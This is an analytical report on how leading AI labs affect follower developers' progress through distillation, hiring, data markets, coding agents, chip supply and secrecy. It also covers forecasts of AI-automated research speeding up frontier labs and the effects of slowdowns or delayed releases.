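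Comparing updates that keep the same pretrained model would also help. UDN notes that DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash, for example, changed only the post-training. Such updates need no new pretraining run, so a chip shortage should affect them less than it affects flagships. If they bring smaller improvements from early 2027 than they did in 2026, the safeguards are a likely cause. Using more compute for reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, could hide the effect, so the comparison should take compute into account. Updates released before February 17 are the most useful, because existing chip rentals can continue until then.

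If the safeguards are causing followers to fall behind, the gap should grow faster in mathematics than in coding. Hiding a model's reasoning withholds most of what a follower wants from a mathematics problem, where the visible answer may be a single number, but much less of what it wants from a coding session, where the commands remain visible. A chip shortage would not obviously produce the same difference.

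## Other ways leading labs speed up or slow smaller developers

A smaller developer that never saw another answer from Claude or GPT would still know which of the leading labs' ideas had worked. It could also hire their former staff, buy from their suppliers and write its code with their tools, but it would still have to compete with the labs for chips and people. Researchers have studied these channels much less than distillation. Most of the evidence is case reports, prices and counts of people changing jobs, and nobody has used it to estimate the channels' effect in months of lag.

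### Knowing what works

Most new ideas in AI research fail, and a lab pays for the failures as well as the successes. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, exactly one works, and each takes a month to test. A lab that tries them in random order needs $(10+1)/2=5.5$ months on average. A follower that knows which one worked needs one month, and a follower that has narrowed the list to three needs two on average. Knowing only that one of the ten works saves no testing time, but it removes the risk that all ten will fail, which may be enough to persuade a lab to start. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because one lab's breakthrough shows other labs that the problem can be solved.

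DeepSeek might not have built a language model at all without ChatGPT. A source told AI Under Heaven that before ChatGPT came out, the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had never appeared. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* adds that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. If these accounts are right, it makes little sense to ask how many months behind DeepSeek would be without the leading labs.

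The best-documented copy is RoseTTAFold, the academic system that came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Its developers knew the outline of Google DeepMind's design, including that it used attention (the mechanism at the heart of Transformers) and predicted a protein's structure directly from related protein sequences. They didn't know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it, details that DeepMind published on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much training compute. We don't know how well its developers would have done without the outline.

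Reasoning models spread even faster. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about a tenth of o1's, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch also reports hearsay that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the quickest imitators are other frontier labs, a breakthrough at one of them doesn't necessarily help followers catch up with the rest.

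Followers also learn from each other's successes. Zhang Chi, a former researcher at ByteDance's Seed lab, told Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that by December 2024 the lab believed it had caught up with GPT-4o, by its own standards. DeepSeek's breakthrough changed that view, and when Zhang joined in early 2025 the whole department was trying to build a reasoning model. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, but ByteDance seems to have been responding to DeepSeek, another Chinese follower. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), notes that some Chinese companies began building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many roughly matched the best open-weight models within six months.

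Followers still need to experiment even when they know what works. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Followers also need time to train a model after they learn of an idea. Zhang has heard that Google can complete a full round of pretraining and post-training in three months, while ByteDance needs about six.

### Staff who change employers

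When a researcher leaves a frontier lab for a follower, the follower gains a worker and that worker's knowledge, while the frontier lab loses only the worker. When a researcher moves the other way, the follower loses a worker and the frontier lab usually learns fewer secrets. Counting job moves therefore doesn't show who benefits, because one person who knows a few key details could be more valuable than a dozen other hires.

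Zeki Data, a British company, has counted moves among 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies, using public information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives these figures:

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
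| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic hires far more people than it loses, so few of its secrets get out this way. Google DeepMind, whose ratio of hires to departures was about 12 in 2023, is a more likely source. But 25% of the people who left it in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, so about two-fifths of the departures only moved knowledge between frontier labs. Another 21% went to Meta.

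Some of the others joined or founded smaller companies. In 2024, two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which makes open models for businesses. DeepMind's share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from almost half in 2022–23 to less than a fifth in 2025–26. Nolan reports that Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained the most. Epoch AI also mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral.

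Leading labs can usually pay researchers more than smaller developers can. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Two Western followers have lost much of their core staff. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has only about 200 employees. At least ten people from Ai2 have joined Microsoft, including the core of the team behind Ai2's open Olmo models, according to GeekWire. Ai2's board chair told GeekWire that the cost of open research at the largest scale is "extraordinary" for a nonprofit. A change in how Ai2's main funder awards money also played a part. Microsoft is itself trying to depend less on OpenAI's models, so this was partly one follower hiring from another.

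The other is Thinking Machines, an American start-up. Keenable's automatically compiled count of press reports lists ten researchers who left it for other leading labs between January and early September 2026, including five co-founders who went back to OpenAI. Those five took their frontier-lab experience back with them, along with whatever they had learned at the start-up.

Universities also lose researchers to industry. A study of 143,000 AI researchers, summarized in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that these moves had been rising up to 2021, and that researchers who moved went on to publish less novel and less cited work. That could mean that companies slow good researchers down, or just keep the best results private.

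Smaller developers can sometimes learn a leading lab's secrets through conversation, without hiring anyone. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as accepted in Silicon Valley that people go home and chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. A small company in San Francisco could benefit from this in a way that one in Paris or Hangzhou can't. But the most obvious beneficiaries are the other frontier labs, which are mostly in the same area.

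### Training data and environments

Developers can now buy the varied training tasks that Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a small American developer, finds hard to build. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them. The start-ups sell "environments", such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for a model to attempt and an automatic grader. A task typically costs $200–2,000. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other labs.

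These prices lend some support to AI Proem's story, in which a dataset costs $10 million and followers later buy part of it for $1–2 million. If exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five, the whole dataset would cost $2–2.5 million without exclusivity, and part of it would cost less. A follower could therefore get most of the discount by waiting.

But other visitors to Chinese labs heard complaints about Chinese data vendors. For Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert asked whether the labs bought the same environments as American companies or had Chinese suppliers. They told him that the Chinese data industry's quality was relatively poor and that it was often better to build environments themselves. One team told Interconnected that trying Chinese data vendors had been a waste of time. Both accounts can be true, since the resold data was made for a frontier lab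 and the complaints are about Chinese vendors. Even so, if resale were a major source of data, we would expect the labs to have mentioned it more often, unless they preferred not to discuss it with foreign visitors.

Labs behind the frontier may also use purchased environments differently than frontier labs do. One founder told Barber and Denain that these labs are more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in RL, because large RL systems are hard to build and worked examples are easy to add to a training set. A successful attempt at a task can serve as a worked example, so purchased environments are a partial substitute for distillation, though a person or model still has to produce the successful attempt.

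Customers are another source of data, so the leaders' success probably hurts followers. Zhang told Into Asia that people use the American models for important work, which gives American labs better feedback and so better models, while Chinese labs get little such feedback. Labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. Interconnected argues that independent labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are keener to distill because they don't have that option. If this is right, some of the distillation makes up for data that followers would have had from customers they lost to the leaders.

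### Frontier coding agents

Engineers at follower labs use the leaders' models to build their own models, even in China, where Anthropic forbids the use of Claude. Interconnects reports that some researchers at the Chinese labs Lambert visited in spring 2026 mentioned building with Chinese tools, but all mentioned building with Claude. China Chatbot, reporting from the same trip, also describes technicians who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build their models. Zhang expects future ByteDance models to be partly built with Claude Code, because the company's international divisions can use it through Cursor, a coding tool.

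Official figures probably understate this use. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* cites a market report that gives Alibaba's coding assistant, Qoder, 47.6% of the Chinese market, but says the report probably counts what companies buy rather than what programmers use. The article also translates a widely read post, apparently by an industry insider, that describes large Chinese companies ignoring or even reimbursing employees' personal subscriptions to Claude.

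In July 2026, Alibaba told its employees to remove all Claude software after users discovered that Claude Code contained code for identifying people in China. The removal may not show how well Alibaba's developers work without Claude. A ChinAI reader with contacts at Alibaba commented that employees also had access to Claude through an internal cloud platform, and it isn't clear whether that access ended.

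Nobody seems to have surveyed followers' staff about how much these tools help them. The closest evidence is METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code. Respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question, and about three times as fast. The value estimates are more useful because people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

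We can turn these answers into a rough speed-up for a whole lab. Progress also depends on compute, so doubling the researchers' productivity doesn't double the lab's. In a separate note about Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) gives a guess that a lab's research and development would go twice as fast if its researchers became 3.5 times as productive. If the lab's speed grows as a power $a$ of the researchers' productivity, then

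$$3.5^{a}=2,\qquad a\approx 0.55,\qquad 1.4^{0.55}\approx 1.2,\qquad 2^{0.55}\approx 1.5$$

If a follower's tools make it 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, then without them it would need a year to make the progress it now makes in 8 to 10 months. Losing the tools would therefore add two to four months to its lag each year.

That is almost certainly too high for dependence on the frontier labs. The survey asked about AI tools of all kinds, and a follower that lost Claude could switch to an open-weight model. In April Zhang told Into Asia that he didn't find Chinese models useful for his own work, but Kimi K3, which came out in July, is much better at coding. People also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, participants overstated the time it saved by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group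 in the survey.

Use among scientists in general seems to be much lower. Velikov's *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* summarizes a study of 15,933 scientists with active accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By February 2026, only 331 (2.1%) had contributed code labeled as Claude Code's work. The study misses anyone who removed the label, and most of these scientists don't work on AI. Still, METR's respondents were probably unusually keen on AI tools, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

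### Dependence at second hand

Many companies build on a follower's open-weight model and never use a frontier lab's outputs. Sequoia Capital cites a study in which models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 the site had more than 113,000 models based on Qwen, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Many of these are small experiments, so the counts measure Qwen's popularity with developers but not how much important work depends on it.

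Some well-known American products are built on Chinese models. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reported on two of them. According to the newsletter Invenew, people traced Cursor's later Composer 2 model to Moonshot's Kimi, and Windsurf confirmed that its SWE-1.5 model runs on a Zhipu model. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself but started fine-tuning it on text from Kimi K2.5.

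If Kimi is more capable because of Claude, so are the products built on it. How much they gain depends on which model they could have used instead. Suppose Kimi is six months behind the frontier and would be ten months behind without frontier outputs, while the next-best open model is eight months behind and got no help from the frontier labs. If those outputs had never been available, a company that builds on Kimi would have used the other model and lost two months, not four. The loss would be larger if the other model had also learned from frontier outputs.

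The same reasoning applies inside China. People in the industry told AI Proem that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were built on DeepSeek's designs, and that some teams preferred to wait for DeepSeek's next release rather than run their own experiments. AI Proem couldn't verify this, and one reader asked why Kimi and GLM would then do better than DeepSeek on benchmarks. Further training may explain the difference. To the extent that the account is true, several developers that seem independent of each other all depend on whatever DeepSeek learned from the leading labs.

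### What the leaders get back

DeepSeek published its memory-saving attention method and the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and any frontier lab can use both. Epoch AI notes that large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy poorer rivals, especially those that release their models. Outsiders also do research on open-weight models. Lambert observes that researchers in both the US and China have switched from Llama to Qwen for their experiments, and he expects their discoveries to reach the frontier too.

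This complicates a measure of dependence that counts help in only one direction. In the earlier example, the follower is six months behind and would be twelve months behind without the leaders, so its dependence is six months. Now suppose one month of the leader's progress came from followers' publications. If neither side could learn from the other, the leader would be a month less advanced and the gap would be eleven months. That is only five months wider than the current gap, even though the follower's dependence is still six months.

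It is unknown how much frontier labs gain from smaller developers' ideas, because the labs rarely disclose which methods they use. The gain could be larger than the number of ideas suggests. Josephson classifies DeepSeek's attention method as one that works best at large scale, so a frontier lab might gain more from it than DeepSeek did.

### Chips, memory and university budgets

The largest buyers can commit to chips and memory years ahead, which leaves less for everyone else. Prices are the best evidence of this. A StoreHub (2026) report on storage research found that contract prices for server memory rose by about 90% in one quarter of early 2026. The report estimates that academic budgets for memory-rich computers lost 40–60% of their purchasing power between when researchers applied for a grant and when they received it. Large cloud companies had already reserved much of the supply through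 long-term contracts.

Money doesn't always get a developer enough chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his teams' main complaint was wanting more chips, and that "we're all supply constrained". Although Nvidia makes the chips, its researchers, who develop the company's own open models, have to compete with its customers for them.

Universities were falling behind industry in computing power before the shortage. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) finds that the computing power of university clusters grows by about 18% a year, compared with 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's computing power to universities' grows nearly eightfold in five years. At IFP's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling, universities would fall about two months further behind every year. This doesn't show that companies took chips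 from universities, which might have bought few more even if the chips had been available.

An older survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, suggests that compute isn't the main problem. More of its 400-odd AI researchers named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, and academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The survey team told AIhub that academics without much compute had already chosen subjects that don't need it. A survey of this kind can't identify the people who matter most for this question, those who gave up on building large models years ago.

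American export rules limit Chinese followers' access to chips much more than competition from OpenAI does. Even if the frontier labs bought fewer Nvidia chips, Chinese labs still couldn't import the best ones. Competition affects them mainly by raising the price of memory and rented computers. Western followers compete with the leaders for chips directly, but they might also benefit in the long run if the leaders' orders pay for new factories. Nobody has measured the harm and the benefit separately.

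### Secrecy and restricted access

The companies that build large models disclose less than they did a year earlier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58, and finds that they are most secretive about training data and compute. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and, as Stanford HAI notes, revised its criteria. But Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31.

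Research papers show signs of a similar change. According to Nolan, DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded work makes up a shrinking share of papers at the leading AI conferences. Companies may be publishing on their own websites instead, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean they are being more secretive.

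A six-month embargo delays a follower by the full six months only if the follower has no other way to learn the idea. Secrecy can be weak protection. For example, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but other labs still had reasoning models within months. Secrecy probably works better for details that don't show in a product, such as how a lab filters its training data.

Secrecy may also hurt the leading labs. Nolan reports that Zeki's founder linked DeepMind's recruiting problems to its stricter publication rules, because many researchers had joined to do open science. Some of them left to start companies. Rules meant to keep ideas inside the lab could therefore have pushed out people who knew those ideas, though higher pay elsewhere would also explain many of the departures.

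The leaders' terms of service mainly hold back the developers that obey them. Those developers have to learn from the leaders indirectly, as Thinking Machines did through Kimi, so they get the leaders' abilities later and in a weaker form. Sequoia Capital, an investor with an interest in the outcome, proposes that frontier labs sell training rights to approved Western companies, but it doesn't estimate how much faster those companies would progress.

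A frontier lab can also cut off a customer. In 2025, Anthropic immediately ended Windsurf's access to its models when OpenAI was reportedly in talks to buy Windsurf, according to KrASIA. KrASIA presents this as one reason developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models.

Labs can also reserve their best models for their own staff or chosen customers. Followers then cannot use those models to write code or to train their own models. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, for example, its employees had a better assistant than any follower could buy. Epoch AI thinks such restrictions could make it hard for labs with little compute to keep up through distillation. Interconnected expects only a temporary setback, because China could build a proper data industry without a technical breakthrough. Both are forecasts, and nobody has measured the effect.

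### The net effect

IFP attributes a fourfold gain in compute, or 6.5 months, to distillation. Competition for chips could outweigh that gain, but only if it took away more than three-quarters of a follower's compute. StoreHub's worst figure, a 60% loss of purchasing power, would cut what a budget buys by a factor of 2.5, equivalent to a delay of about 4.3 months. That overstates the leaders' effect on most followers, since it applies only to memory-rich systems and attributes the whole price rise to the leaders.

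A Chinese lab that distills heavily therefore probably still benefits on net, but not by a large margin. If distillation were worth only three months, as some of the alternative assumptions about compute imply, a loss of 4.3 months would outweigh it.

But we don't know whether the leading labs speed up or slow down a developer like Ai2 overall. Ai2 pays market prices for its hardware, and large companies can hire away its best people. It can also read what the leading labs publish, write code with their agents, and train on other models' outputs, as it did for Olmo 3. However, it gives away its own data and methods, which the leading labs are free to use.

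## Forecasts of how the dependence will change

The main reason to expect followers to depend more on the frontier labs is automated AI research, which means using AI models to build better ones. A lab that has just trained a strong model can use it to help develop the next one before anyone else has access to it, as The Rundown AI notes. A frontier lab can also afford to run more copies. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If models do more of the research, the labs with the best models and the most chips should improve faster than the rest and produce a growing share of the advances in AI.

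But followers also do research with AI, using whatever models they can rent or download, so the forecast depends on how much AI speeds up each side. There is now decent evidence about the leaders but hardly any about the followers.

### How much faster the leaders are improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

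Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of about twice.

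According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Other developers may also have sped up less. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

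Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. By its rough conversion from researchers' productivity to a lab's speed, a twelvefold gain would make Anthropic nearly four times as fast, about double what the benchmarks show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

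OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary a lot by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about it.

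| Type of work | Success rate of OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Building environments is near the bottom, and is one of the jobs Millidge considers hardest in RL. People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas in their parts of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions together with the company's coding agent. The success rates may partly reflect changes in which tasks staff give to agents, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more research activity doesn't by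 itself show that science is progressing faster.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about $1/0.6\approx1.7$ times as productive. By METR's conversion, that makes a lab only about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The answers are opinions, and teams would presumably lose their least essential people first, which would make these estimates too high. But people probably answer a question about trade-offs more carefully than a poll about speed.

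OpenAI's benchmark data also show a smaller acceleration. On its internal version of ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. AI is probably speeding up the leaders, but a doubling at every frontier lab is less certain than the headline about Anthropic suggests.

### Where the acceleration might lead

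In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

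Todd's dates are based on the assumption that a curve that rose steeply over six months will keep rising at a similar rate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. OpenAI mentions two possible limits, compute and the tasks that are hard to automate, which take up more of researchers' time as agents do the rest. But recent forecasts have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

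If the leaders keep accelerating, price will be one obstacle to followers sharing the speed-up. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, three to six times what Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a follower that rents them does. A follower can run an open-weight model more cheaply, but the agent will be weaker and the follower will need its own chips. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a follower.

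### A longer lag and a greater dependence are different predictions

A follower could fall further behind the leaders without depending more on them, or the reverse. People often treat the two as the same when they predict that automated research will cause both.

Forecasts differ on whether the lag will grow or shrink. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast of a nine-month Chinese lag. But NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, as saying that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon be gone. He was responding to AISI's figures for open-weight models.

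When the leaders start to pull away, the follower's lag can shrink at first. In the running example, the frontier is at 160, the follower is at 148, and both gain 2 points a month. Suppose AI doubles the leaders' pace to 4 points a month and raises the follower's to 3, the largest increase that METR's survey of technical workers would support.

| Months later | Frontier | Follower | Gap in points | Observed lag |
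|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 148 | 12 | 6 months |
| 4 | 176 | 160 | 16 | 4 months |
| 12 | 208 | 184 | 24 | 6 months |
| 24 | 256 | 220 | 36 | 9 months |

For the first four months, the follower is passing through scores that the frontier moved through slowly, so its lag falls even though the gap in points grows. Anyone who extrapolated from the lag over those months would predict that the follower was about to catch up. This may not be what happened in 2026, but supporting Padmanabhuni's forecast would require evidence from the gap in points as well as the lag.

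Dependence can also grow while the observed lag stays the same. Suppose, as before, that the frontier doubles its pace, but that the follower now repeats what the frontier did six months earlier. Its lag stays at six months for as long as it can keep copying. A follower that had never had any help would be at 136 today and, if it gained 2 points a month, would reach 184 in two years, eighteen months after the frontier did.

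If the leaders withhold each model for nine months longer, the follower instead repeats what they did fifteen months earlier.

| | Observed lag | Lag without the leaders | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| In two years, with releases as prompt as now | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| In two years, with releases nine months later | 15 months | 18 months | 3 months |

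Here the lag is how far the follower is behind the models inside the labs. When releases are prompt, dependence doubles and the lag doesn't change. When releases are late, the lag more than doubles and dependence halves, because the follower has less to draw on and would do almost as well by itself. In this example, automated research alone increases dependence, but dependence can fall below its starting level if the leader keeps the results to itself.

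Anthropic withheld some of its results in 2026. METR's report covers three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when the report came out on November 5. The acceleration is clearest in models like these. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Including newer unreleased models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

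Information about methods is also getting scarcer. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap. The commercial motive alone would explain the redactions, so they are weak evidence of how much a follower could gain from the secrets. They do mean that followers will learn less from Anthropic's publications. Outsiders already learn about advances late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning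 threshold for automated research by mid-July, almost four months before METR published the review.

Dependence could also fall because followers can use what they have already borrowed to do their own research. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese labs have borrowed most in coding and are closest to the American labs there. It also points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes by itself can help to build its successor. A follower that learned coding from Claude can now use its own coding agent to look for new methods, and it keeps that agent if Claude becomes unavailable. Its progress would then depend on chips, which it needs to run both the agents and their experiments.

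### Amodei's warning

In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the same essay, he warned against slowing down by more than the American lead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by 80,000 Hours, drew the stronger conclusion that every month counts because the United States is only six to nine months ahead.

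Both assume that each month of slowdown takes a month off the lead, as if the followers' speed didn't depend on the leaders'. *America First* and Hindustan Times' water-skier comparison assume that it does. The comparison takes this to the extreme, since a water-skier has no engine and sinks when the boat stops.

Real followers are somewhere in between. They have chips, capable researchers and methods of their own, but they also use a lot of the leaders' work. ChinaTalk tries to work out what would happen to such followers if American labs faced limits on what they put into research, and what would happen if those labs delayed their releases.

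### Limits on compute and automation

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink American labs' lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Losing a large share of compute therefore sets a lab back less than it might seem. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose 3.25 months. It would have to give up three-quarters to lose 6.5 months, IFP's estimate of the whole American lead.

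That applies to a one-time cut, after which compute keeps growing as before. Freezing compute sets a developer back further because the loss accumulates. In the simulation by Gundlach and colleagues, a leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve 2.8-fold. With compute frozen, better methods alone would bring as much progress in a year as the leader used to make in 4.7 months.

What followers do in that year depends on where they get their methods. IFP expected China's stock of AI chips to grow 1.9-fold during 2027.

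- If Chinese labs' methods also improve 2.8-fold, whether through their own research or by copying, they make about 7.6 months of progress. The American lead shrinks from 6.5 months to about 3.5, and it would take a little over two years of frozen compute to lose it.
- If their methods don't improve at all, because they relied on the leaders and the leaders now publish nothing, they make only about 3 months of progress. The American lead grows to about 8 months, even though the American labs are the ones that slowed down.

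Both cases are too simple. Leaders with frozen compute could run fewer new experiments, so their methods would probably improve more slowly than 2.8-fold. IFP also made its forecast for Chinese chips before the November rule on renting them, and that rule could remove much of the expected growth. But ChinaTalk's conclusion holds under a fairly wide range of assumptions, mainly because China is so short of chips. It would not hold if Chinese labs obtained far more chips than IFP expected, or found much better methods by themselves.

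The other input ChinaTalk considers is the use of AI for AI research. If METR's guesses are right, banning it would slow Anthropic from twice its old pace to about 1.2 times that pace. A follower still moving at the old pace would keep falling behind, but more slowly. A follower whose own use of AI made it 1.5 times as fast would gain 0.3 months of old-pace progress each month, and would close a 6.5-month gap in about 22 months. So a rule that only removed the recent speedup would not threaten the lead unless followers kept a speedup of their own.

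Qian concludes that China's other possible advantages would not change frontier progress much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without chips. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian's conclusion seems right for a slowdown of a year or two but less certain for a longer one.

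### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other case, American labs continue their research at the same pace but test each model for longer before releasing it. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese labs and American labs delay their releases by six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two sides may hardly change.

Release delays can widen the true gap by no more than the followers' dependence, which IFP and ChinaTalk put at roughly seven months for China. In the running example, a follower six months behind would drop to twelve months behind the models inside the labs. It would have been that far behind with no help at all, so longer delays would set it back no further. Delays would probably widen the gap by less than the full dependence, since researchers would still change employers and talk to their friends.

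If ChinaTalk is wrong and the followers need nothing from the leaders, the leaders' unreleased models would still keep their full lead, but the followers would gain on the released ones, which could hurt the leaders' sales. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue in this case, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so the American companies could lose quite a lot of revenue before their Chinese rivals matched them. Over several years, though, the lost revenue would mean the American companies could buy fewer chips.

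A delay also prevents followers' engineers from using the newest coding agents while the leaders' own staff still can. If automated research matters as much as METR's results suggest, this could slow followers more than the loss of training text, and ChinaTalk's example would understate the effect of a delay because it counts only months of new models.

### Would followers stall?

Millidge doubts it, because followers could pay experts to provide the head start in RL that a stronger model's outputs give them. To keep moving at full speed this way, they would need the money for those experts and enough compute for the extra RL. Millidge's argument covers only outputs, and leaves open how a follower would choose its research directions without a leader to show which ones work.

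ByteDance's progress since it stopped distilling closed models suggests that other developers would progress more slowly without distillation, but not stall. However, ByteDance has more chips than a start-up and could still draw on the leaders' ideas and other companies' open-weight models.

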